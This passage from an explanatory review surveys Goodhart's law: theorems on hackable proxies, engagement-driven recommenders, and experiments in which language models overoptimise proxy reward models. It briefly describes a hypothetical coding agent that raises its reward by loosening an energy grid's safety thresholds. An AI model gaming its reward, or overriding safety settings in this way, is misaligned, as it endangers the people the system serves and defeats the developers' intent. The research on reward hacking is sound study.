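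The theorem also assumes that the proxy does not depend at all on the omitted attribute. Watch time probably depends somewhat on usefulness, since some viewers leave a feed that never teaches them anything. Optimising watch time may still cause harm, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration, a designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value eventually falls whichever two of these the proxy includes. They propose two remedies. If the optimiser leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, gains in the proxy are gains in the goal, but the designer would have to know which attributes to protect. Alternatively, the designer can keep changing the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. Each round then improves the goal, provided the optimiser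 wastes nothing and moves slowly enough. In the feed example, the company would reward gripping videos only until there were 50 of them.

### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy could be safe however anyone optimised it. They call a proxy unhackable if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can never raise the proxy while lowering the goal, and hackable otherwise.

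Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms with more points is worth less to the owner than one with fewer points. If the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable, but does not always do so. A proxy that gives each room 1 point is unhackable when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because cleaning the first two rooms then scores more than cleaning the third but is worth less.

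This kind of safety disappears once the robot can choose at random. The proxy that ignores the kitchen ranks cleaning the attic one day in ten, which scores 0.1 on average and is worth 0.1 to the owner, above cleaning the kitchen every day, which scores 0 and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every such randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal is constant. They also show that for any finite set of policies, at least one less trivial unhackable pair of proxy and goal exists.

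Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable, but this result is weak because it shows only that some harmful change would raise the proxy, not that optimisation would produce that change. For example, a proxy with normally distributed errors is hackable because a mediocre video can outscore a good one, yet the average value of the goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest studying when limited optimisation of a hackable proxy is safe.

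Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to what a company would want to know. They call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the goal under some reference policy, but fully optimising it leaves the goal lower than that policy would. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition formally and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If the reference policy is to show videos at random, no proxy with independent errors is hackable in this sense, however heavy-tailed the errors are, but the proxy in the bait example is.

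### Staying close to the starting point

A common safeguard is the kind of penalty in Gans's model, which discourages drift from a starting policy. Developers of language models use one when they train a model on a reward learned from human ratings. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the probability of output x under the starting policy and P(x) its probability under the new one.

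Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies obtain an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. These policies behave almost exactly like the starting policy, except that they very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. Suppose an error above x has a probability of 1/x³ under the starting policy. The new policies in the table make errors above a certain size more common and otherwise change nothing.

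| Errors made more common | Old probability | New probability | Gain in average proxy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | More than 10 | 0.15 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | More than 10 | 0.0024 |
| Above 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | More than 10 | 0.00003 |

With standard normal errors, the smallest divergence that raises the average error by 10 is 50. With heavy-tailed errors, the divergence needed for the same increase can be close to zero. If the goal has a light tail, its average then stays close to where it started, because nearly all outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a policy that earns a very high reward but is no more useful than the starting policy. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation has achieved nothing, not that it has caused a disaster.

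The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case the goal might still improve. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit, the goal rises without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but using the best one for 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. Reward models of this kind therefore seem to have light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Other researchers have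 nevertheless measured overoptimisation in training experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depend on the goal.

A company that lets a new ranking differ only slightly from the old one faces a similar risk. If the new ranking changes one place in 10,000, an average measure of drift will hardly increase. Capping each item's score would bound the proxy and so prevent the effect. But if a few videos are hundreds of times more valuable than the rest, the capped scores would understate the difference.

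### How capable the optimiser is

Limiting the optimiser's capability is another possible safeguard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In one example, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software and earns a reward for keeping outages few. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a skilled agent could raise its reward by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them. An agent that took random actions would probably do little harm, because its changes to the software would rarely be accepted.

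They compare two uninformed approaches, acting without any knowledge and fully optimising an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. They assume that acting without knowledge turns out much better, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. They then prove that a fully capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its objective contains at least

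(1/p) × d

bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and d grows with the gap between the safety threshold and what an arbitrary objective would achieve. If each outcome is hard to reach, the designer has to describe a great many acceptable ones in advance.

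The number of bits required depends on the assumptions. If p is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective is worth about 0.01, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical photo file. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by supposing that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of descriptions.

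The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem lets outcomes form groups of equal value, but knowing the value of one group still reveals nothing about another. That is implausible for videos, since someone who enjoys one film about boats will probably enjoy another. The designer must also fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, whereas companies often revise their ranking formulas.

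Marklund and colleagues' other main result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. For any positive amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that contains no more than that amount and that, optimised at a suitable pressure, lets the agent do better than it would without knowledge. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, and it does not specify the right level of pressure.

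If a company shifts views towards high-scoring videos according to Gans's formula for the three videos, average quality initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and quality in the original mix. So if the two are positively correlated, a small enough first shift of this kind always raises average quality.

### Which version of "any proxy fails" is true

It is essentially proved that any imperfect proxy is hackable if the optimiser can choose freely among randomised policies. However hard an imperfect proxy is optimised, though, people do not necessarily end up worse off than with no optimisation. Independent errors, whether normal or of any other kind, cannot have that effect. Nor does every bit of optimisation do harm.

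Some results hold only under particular conditions. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, they can eliminate the gains from optimising it, and if they are largest for bad items, they can turn those gains into losses. If resources are scarce and returns diminish, optimising a fixed proxy will come at the expense of whatever it leaves out.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further and say that a strong Goodhart regime "plausibly represents the default" for AI systems under heavy optimisation. They argue that the gap between what developers intend and what a system pursues is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. But, as with the general argument, predicting harm requires evidence about the errors real systems make, which the theorems do not supply. The researchers' point about the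 breaking point matters more where a mistake is irreversible than on a video site, which can make changes in small steps.

Real feeds may not meet these assumptions. Independence is doubtful, because creators who can't make a satisfying video still have reason to make one that is hard to stop watching. Without independence, the goal is no longer guaranteed to stay at or above its original average. Optimisation pressure also can't be infinite, because a feed chooses from a finite pool. And since a weighted sum of probabilities has a maximum, the feed's score can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. It can still behave as if it had one within its range, for instance if a few posts have a hundred times the usual probability of a reply.

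The theorems about selection also assume that showing videos changes neither the videos nor the viewers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang relax this assumption in a small simulation of a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has shown. The designers' measure underestimates how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 random settings of the recommender, the measure and the user's true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The setting that scored best on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting gave 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this compelling evidence about real platforms, since they chose the model and its numbers themselves.

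Even where the errors are independent, the guarantee compares the feed with a random sample of everything in the pool. On a site where most uploads are spam or accidental recordings, such a sample is easy to beat. A feed that is past its peak can still be much better than the sample but worse than it was a year earlier.

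## Models of users and creators: why engagement and value come apart

The theorems take a proxy's errors as given. Several small mathematical models offer explanations for why a user would keep watching videos that are not worth her time, and why a creator would make them. In most of these models, the goal is the user's utility, meaning how much more she gains from a visit, by her own considered judgement, than from whatever else she would have done with the time.

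### An impulsive and a deliberate self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who notices that he has eaten a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. The paper assumes that the company, like a kind host, wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading their behaviour.

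In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user watches a stream of videos. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, a video hooks her impulsive self, and she watches the next one without asking whether she wants to. Otherwise her deliberate self decides, and she stays only if she still wants to watch. After each video, she remains interested with probability q. A video is worth v to her on average until she loses interest and nothing afterwards, and each one takes time worth W to her. Her deliberate self also decides whether to open the site, taking into account how often she will get hooked.

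On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos before she has had enough, and then another p/(1 − p) because she can't stop. So

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If her utility would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. In the next table, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per visit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
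| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these feeds keep her for ten videos, but one gives her a utility of 10 and the other a utility of zero. A company that records only the length of her visits cannot tell them apart. If it makes the original feed steadily more moreish, engagement doubles and then falls to zero when she quits the site. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the most engaging feed always leaves the user with a utility of zero.

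In practice, moreish videos may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v = 2 + p. As p rises, engagement and utility at first grow together. Utility peaks at about 6.5, when she watches about 6.2 videos per visit, and overoptimisation begins there. Engagement keeps rising until it peaks at about 14.5 videos, by which point utility has fallen to zero.

A site's design can have the same effect as its content. If a page shows five thumbnails and each has a 20% chance of hooking her, the chance that at least one does is 67%. More options also give her deliberate self a better choice, so the best number for her is usually more than one. In this version of the model, the number that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number best for her. Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case where it is lower, because more options make her warier of staying.

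The model counts only the deliberate self's view, so the videos she watches while hooked bring her no benefit. Someone who thinks an idle half-hour needs no justification could reject that assumption. The model also assumes that she foresees her own weakness, which is why she never does worse on average than if she stayed away. If she underestimated p, she might keep opening a site that made her worse off, and field experiments have found self-control problems of roughly this kind. The model leaves out habits, which may matter a great deal for overuse.

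### When engagement is a good proxy

Kleinberg and colleagues also work out when engagement is a reliable guide to utility. If the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, then either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer with videos that are worth less. The second case can occur without an impulsive self. Suppose that each good repair video is worth 3 and has a 50% chance of being all she needs. She watches two on average, for a utility of 4. If the site instead splits the repair into a long series, where each part is worth 1.3 and has a 10% chance of being enough, she watches ten on average and her utility falls to 3.

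On a platform where neither problem is serious, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, every available feed has an average value per video within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed keeps the user for five videos, which gives her a utility of about 5. By Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, showing her the most engaging feed instead lowers her utility by at most 0.61. They compare such platforms to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of salad. A company running one can make full use of its data on behaviour. The same site may offer both this kind of content and the kind for which the problems are serious, for example science videos and celebrity gossip.

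The model does not measure how moreish any actual site is. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction falls as visits get longer, the content is probably too moreish. However, this test can miss a lot of harm. In the feed with p = 0.75, visits of ten videos are worth 2.1 to her on average and visits of one video are worth 1, so the longer visits look better. Yet raising p from 0 to 0.75 left her worse off by 3 per visit. The order reverses only at p = 0.83, where ten-video visits are worth 0.3. A company would learn more from the kind of randomised experiment that detects causal failure.

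Another test is to suggest breaks. If many people leave as soon as one appears, something other than interest was probably keeping them. Suppose that breaks replace a fifth of the videos, last as long as a video, and neither hook nor satisfy anyone. Utility then rises from 0 to 1.75 in the feed with p = 0.83, but falls from 5 to 3.75 in the original feed, where the breaks take up time that she would have enjoyed. So how much a remedy helps also depends on how moreish the content is.

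A user can change what an app recommends to her, but it takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while she works but listens for longer when the app plays something else. To get calm recommendations, she has to deliberately refuse the other music often enough that calm music becomes the more engaging choice. If the other music keeps her listening twice as long, she has to refuse it more than half the time.

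### Popular and niche items

Engagement can fail as a proxy for value even if users never do anything they regret, because a click counts the same whether someone likes an item a little or loves it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows how much a company can lose by ignoring the difference.

In their model, a site recommends two items on each visit, and the user takes the one she values more, or neither. Engagement is the share of visits on which she takes one. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else. If one user in a hundred is a fan, niche items are worth 99 to her, so their average value across all users is zero. Every value also varies at random from item to item.

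When the site shows two popular items, users take one on 84% of visits. When it replaces one of them with a niche item, fans of that item nearly always take something, but other users do so on only 76% of visits. Besbes and colleagues prove that, however patient a company is, it maximises engagement by showing only popular items if fans are rare enough, which means it never learns who the fans are.

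Their alternative is a rule called PEAR (Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations), which works without measuring utility.

1. The site shows each new user one popular and one niche item.
2. After every visit, it updates the probability that she is a fan.
3. If that probability falls below its starting value, the site shows her only popular items from then on. Otherwise it continues with one of each.

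When fans of the niche item are very rare and very keen, the site can stop showing it to a user the first time they pass over it. About 91% of non-fans do so on their first visit, so the search for fans takes little more than one visit per user. The table compares PEAR with showing only popular items. A weight of 0.9 means that the company values each visit nine tenths as much as the one before.

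| Weight of the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

As the company becomes more patient, PEAR approaches both the highest possible utility and the highest possible engagement.

The gain in utility depends on how much Besbes and colleagues assume fans value niche items. In their model, the rarer fans are, the more each one values niche items, so together they always add about 1 to the average utility of a visit, which is 1.86 with popular items alone. If the one user in a hundred who is a fan valued niche items at 3 instead of 99, even a company that recognised every fan immediately could raise average utility by only about 1%.

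The conflict between engagement and utility is also fragile, because the table assumes that fans are vanishingly rare. If one user in a hundred is a fan, PEAR produces more engagement than popular items alone once the weight on the next visit exceeds about 0.984, because fans no longer leave without finding anything they want. A patient company that cared only about engagement would then look for fans anyway. Similarly, in the model from *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, better recommendations increase engagement by moving people from a popular default to the title that suits them best.

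Besbes and colleagues also simulate a company that knows nothing about how users value each kind of item. It shows everyone a mixture for a fixed number of visits and then whichever kind the user chose more often. The conflict persists when the values of niche items have a large enough tail parameter, so that few users like them but some like them enormously. (They describe this as a lighter tail, but a larger parameter makes the extreme values more common, which is a heavier one.)

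To test the model on a real site, a company would have to measure how much people value what they choose, for example by asking what they would pay for it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings brought consumers substantial but uneven gains over a single bestseller list. That fits the idea that popular items serve some people poorly. But it is evidence for personalisation in general, which a site can also base on predicted engagement.

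### Creators who choose between clickbait and quality

A ranking also changes what creators make, which is an example of the adversarial mechanism. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who each make one item and compete to have it recommended. A creator can put effort into quality, which users like, or into tricks such as clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. The company recommends the most engaging item that the user would accept, and she accepts any item whose utility to her is at least zero.

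In a simple case with two creators and identical users,

engagement = quality + tricks

utility = 1 + quality − tricks

The 1 is what she gets from an item with neither. Each unit of quality lowers the creator's payoff by 1, and a recommendation raises it by 1. The model then gives these averages for the items users see.

| The company ranks by | Cost of a unit of tricks | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Utility |
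|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When tricks take no effort to add, each creator adds them until the user can barely stand the item. Creators can then raise engagement further only by improving quality, because a better item can carry more tricks before she rejects it. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, leaving her with no net value. Under random recommendations, creators make no effort, but she still gets the value of 1 that a plain item provides. Immorlica and colleagues prove that whenever users are identical and a plain item has positive value, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations.

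Some of their results favour engagement ranking. When users are identical, it produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality, whatever tricks cost, and the same average quality if tricks are free. No company can fully rank by quality, because quality is hard to observe. When users differ moderately in how well they tolerate tricks, engagement ranking can leave them better off than random recommendations, because an item that a less tolerant user barely accepts still gives a more tolerant user some enjoyment.

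If there are N types of user with very different tolerances, a creator can realistically aim at only one of them, and such a small audience gives the creator little reason to put effort into quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases in which average quality is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking, even though tricks take no effort. When N is large, engagement can also be lower than under quality ranking. A company that wants only engagement may therefore do better to rank by something else, because creators respond to whatever it ranks by.

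They also suggest that a company might raise quality by publishing its formula, because this makes tricks easier. In their model, average quality falls as tricks take more effort, because creators could have put that effort into quality. But this measure of quality leaves out how annoying the tricks are. In the table, when tricks take no effort, quality rises from 0.14 to 0.67 but the user's utility falls from 0.08 to 0. The model therefore gives no reason to think that publishing the formula would make these users happier.

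Immorlica and colleagues tested one of their predictions, that quality and tricks go together, on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users who had rated the top ten tweets in each of two feeds. They measured tricks by the anger readers saw in a tweet and quality by its number of likes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. It was close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. These correlations are weak, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are themselves a form of engagement. The data would look much the same if anger attracted likes regardless of quality.

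The model's bleakest result is that users end up with nothing, but this requires creators to know exactly how much users will put up with and to compete until they reach that limit. People who post for their friends probably do neither. An ordinary holdout group cannot test the prediction, because its members see videos that creators made for everybody else. A company would have to change the formula for a whole market, such as one country, and compare what creators produced there and elsewhere.

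### Tastes that follow the recommendations

A feed may also change what its users like, an effect that the designers in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation underestimated. Every item in the simulation is a number, and the user likes items close to her current taste. After t recommendations, that taste is

(a × original taste + sum of recommendations) / (a + t)

where a smaller a means that she is easier to influence. The true value of a is 5, but the designers assume 50. If her original taste is 0.2 and the first ten recommendations are all 0, the designers expect her taste to be 0.17 when it is in fact 0.07.

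After each item, she says whether she would prefer a higher or a lower number, and the next recommendation moves that way. The designers control only the step size. They chose 0.19, which looked best under their assumption, but 0.31 would have given her far more satisfaction.

The loss was so large partly because of how the simulation scores satisfaction. A recommendation that misses the user's taste by 0.1 earns about 100 points, and one that misses by 0.01 earns about 9,100, so a few near-perfect matches can outweigh everything else. A score that fell more gradually with distance might well show a much smaller loss. The score also uses her current taste, so a recommender that pulled her taste towards its own suggestions would score as highly as one that matched her original taste. A user who would rather have kept her original taste might want a different goal.

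Exploration also seems to matter in other models. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) cites theoretical work in which users' positions can drift to extremes unless the system keeps trying new things. Even when tastes stay the same, a feed can get stuck because it learns from responses to its own recommendations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment and argues that fresh data can help a system correct mistaken estimates of what users like.

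Researchers cannot easily tell from clicks alone whether a feed has changed someone's taste or merely discovered it. A better test would be to give a random group recommendations that ignore their behaviour while everyone else keeps the personalised feed, and months later ask both groups to choose among items that neither feed had selected.

### When the most active users set the ranking

Some people like and share articles far more often than others, and a ranking that rewards these actions gives those people more influence over what everyone else sees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect with a model and two experiments. The model ranks news articles by popularity, which grows with every click and gets a bonus if the user then likes or shares the article.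 The ranking can also be personalised, so that only clicks from people on the same political side count. Users' tastes stay fixed, and only the order of the articles changes.

The first experiment measured how people behave when their actions do not affect the ranking. In May and June 2025, 432 people in the United States each saw four lists of ten articles in random order. Each list covered a single news event related to gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change, with articles from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article per list and then said whether they would like or share it.

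Moving up one place made an article about 9% more likely to attract a click, so an article in the top place was about twice as likely to be clicked as one in the bottom place. People at the political extremes chose articles that matched their own position about one and a half times as often as they would have by chance, and people in the centre did so about twice as often. About half of those at the extremes would have liked or shared what they read, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

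In the second experiment, each participant's actions changed the list that later participants saw. D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 1,534 people and ran 24 separate rankings, three for each combination of topic and ranking rule. About 253 participants contributed to each ranking. One rule counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other personalised the list fully and added a bonus of 100 clicks for a like or share.

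Under the second rule, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20% among both left-leaning and right-leaning participants, mostly at the expense of centrist articles. Participants in the centre showed no significant change. Averaged across the four topics, extreme-right articles moved from position 7.7 to 3.2 in the lists right-leaning participants saw. The measure of extreme reading rose for every topic, though not significantly for climate change. The gap between what the left and the right read widened for every topic except gender policies.

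The significance tests used individual clicks, which are not independent within a ranking because each click affects the next list. The pattern of results held when D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. But with only three rankings per combination, the experiment was too small for a test that treated each ranking as one observation.

The experiment also changed personalisation and the engagement bonus together, so it cannot separate their effects. The simulations varied them separately, and personalisation widened the gap between left and right more than the bonus did. Researchers would need to test all four combinations to find out whether the same holds for real people.

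Nobody asked the participants whether they valued the articles more under one rule than the other, or measured whether their opinions changed. A reader on the far right may have been pleased to find more articles from her own side near the top. Whether the shift was harmful therefore depends on whether we judge it by the reader's goal or by that of a society that wants less division. The participants were also paid to pick one article from every list, whereas people using a real platform can close it if they dislike what it shows them.

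## Training experiments in which the true goal is known

Researchers can't look up how much a reader on a real feed valued an article, so they rarely see the point at which more optimisation begins to do harm. In a training experiment, they choose the goal themselves. They build a proxy from limited information about that goal, train a system on the proxy, and score the system on both the proxy and the goal as training goes on. They can then plot how the goal score changes, from the first gains to any later loss. However, the chosen goal is itself a stand-in for what people want, and is often just another computer model.

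### Gold and proxy reward models

Much of this work concerns training chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly on the reward model, which serves as a proxy for the raters' judgement. Tracing overoptimisation with real raters would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the raters.

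Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

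With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original, and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold score improves and β how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the curve for any number of answers, n. The next table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

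| Answers drawn (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at about 150 answers, has lost a third of its gain by 60,000, and would lose the rest by about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

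Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Among the language models being optimised, one with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early, and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

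Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, because optimisation produces answers unlike those they trained the proxy on. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not explain a fall. Heavy-tailed errors could, but Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in the reward models they examined.

The experiment does not account for any gap between what raters choose and what they want. If people prefer answers that merely look correct, a gold model trained on their choices will also favour those answers, and its score will keep rising as the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues also note that their reward models may resemble one another more than any of them resembles a person.

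### What later experiments changed

The same pattern appears under other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the goal, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a likely cause, did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. In *GRAM-R²* (2025), the score from a separate reward model began to fall early in training while the proxy score rose. The paper reports that reward models that reason before scoring reduce the problem.

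*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured the goal directly, as a legal-reasoning model's accuracy, without using a second model to stand in for it. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. In a comparison on 320 examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier errors. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

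Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models that perform equally well on held-out comparisons also perform equally well under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give a reason to doubt that testing on held-out comparisons is enough. They trained language models to write stories and used the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter judge model as the goal. They had trained this gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the one with more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

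Raychev and colleagues trained two kinds of smaller judge on the gold judge's verdicts: quick judges, which give a verdict at once, and reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But when the smaller judges were used to train story writers, the quick judges produced the writer with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and in five of these the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. The researchers also trained writers with earlier versions of one reasoning judge, and a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than a later one with 82.3%. Accuracy on existing stories is therefore a poor basis for choosing between proxies.

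Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. Larger writers reached higher peak gold ratings but, under a reasoning judge, started to decline sooner. The gold rating peaked at about step 130 for the writer with 8 billion parameters, step 320 for the 4-billion writer, and step 460, near the end of the run, for the two smallest. Gao and colleagues had not seen larger models peak sooner, but they measured training progress by divergence rather than steps, so the two results may be compatible.

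The gold judge may also have failed as a measure of good writing. In one of the winning configurations, 94% of the best-rated writer's stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the quick judges' side 42 times, about what chance would produce. The gold judge was also a quick judge from the same model family, so the writers may have learned preferences that it shared with the smaller judges.

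A common remedy is to retrain the reward model as the system changes. If α and β stay the same in every round, Gao's formula implies that splitting the training into k rounds, with a fresh reward model in each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems and their evaluators often come to share blind spots. Errors would then carry over from one round to the next, and retraining would help less than the formula predicts.

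### How often the goal falls, and when to stop

Experiments on a handful of reward models cannot show how common overoptimisation is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied decision problems small enough for them to calculate how well a policy does. In one type, an agent crosses a grid of up to 14 by 14 squares and collects a reward that depends on where it lands. For each problem they drew two random sets of rewards, used one as the goal, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies that ranged from close to the goal to nearly unrelated to it.

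Karwowski and colleagues found that optimising the proxy first helped the goal and then harmed it in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the rest, optimising the proxy fully served the goal at least as well as optimising it partly. The 19.3% includes very small falls and depends on how they sampled the rewards. It is not an estimate of how often real systems fail, because designers do not pick proxies at random.

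In their geometric explanation, each policy is a point whose coordinates give how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the goal each increase in a fixed direction. An optimiser that takes the steepest route starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90°, the goal rises as well. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the goal may fall as it moves in the new direction.

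A feed with ten places works the same way. Suppose a gripping video scores 2 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the viewer, a useful video scores 1 and is worth 2, and a dull video scores 0 and is worth 0.

| Stage | Useful | Gripping | Dull | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dull videos run out | 2 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

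Replacing a dull video with a gripping one raises the proxy by 2 and the goal by 1, so the optimiser does that first. Once the dull videos are gone, it can raise the proxy only by replacing useful videos with gripping ones, and each replacement raises the proxy by 1 but lowers the goal by 1.

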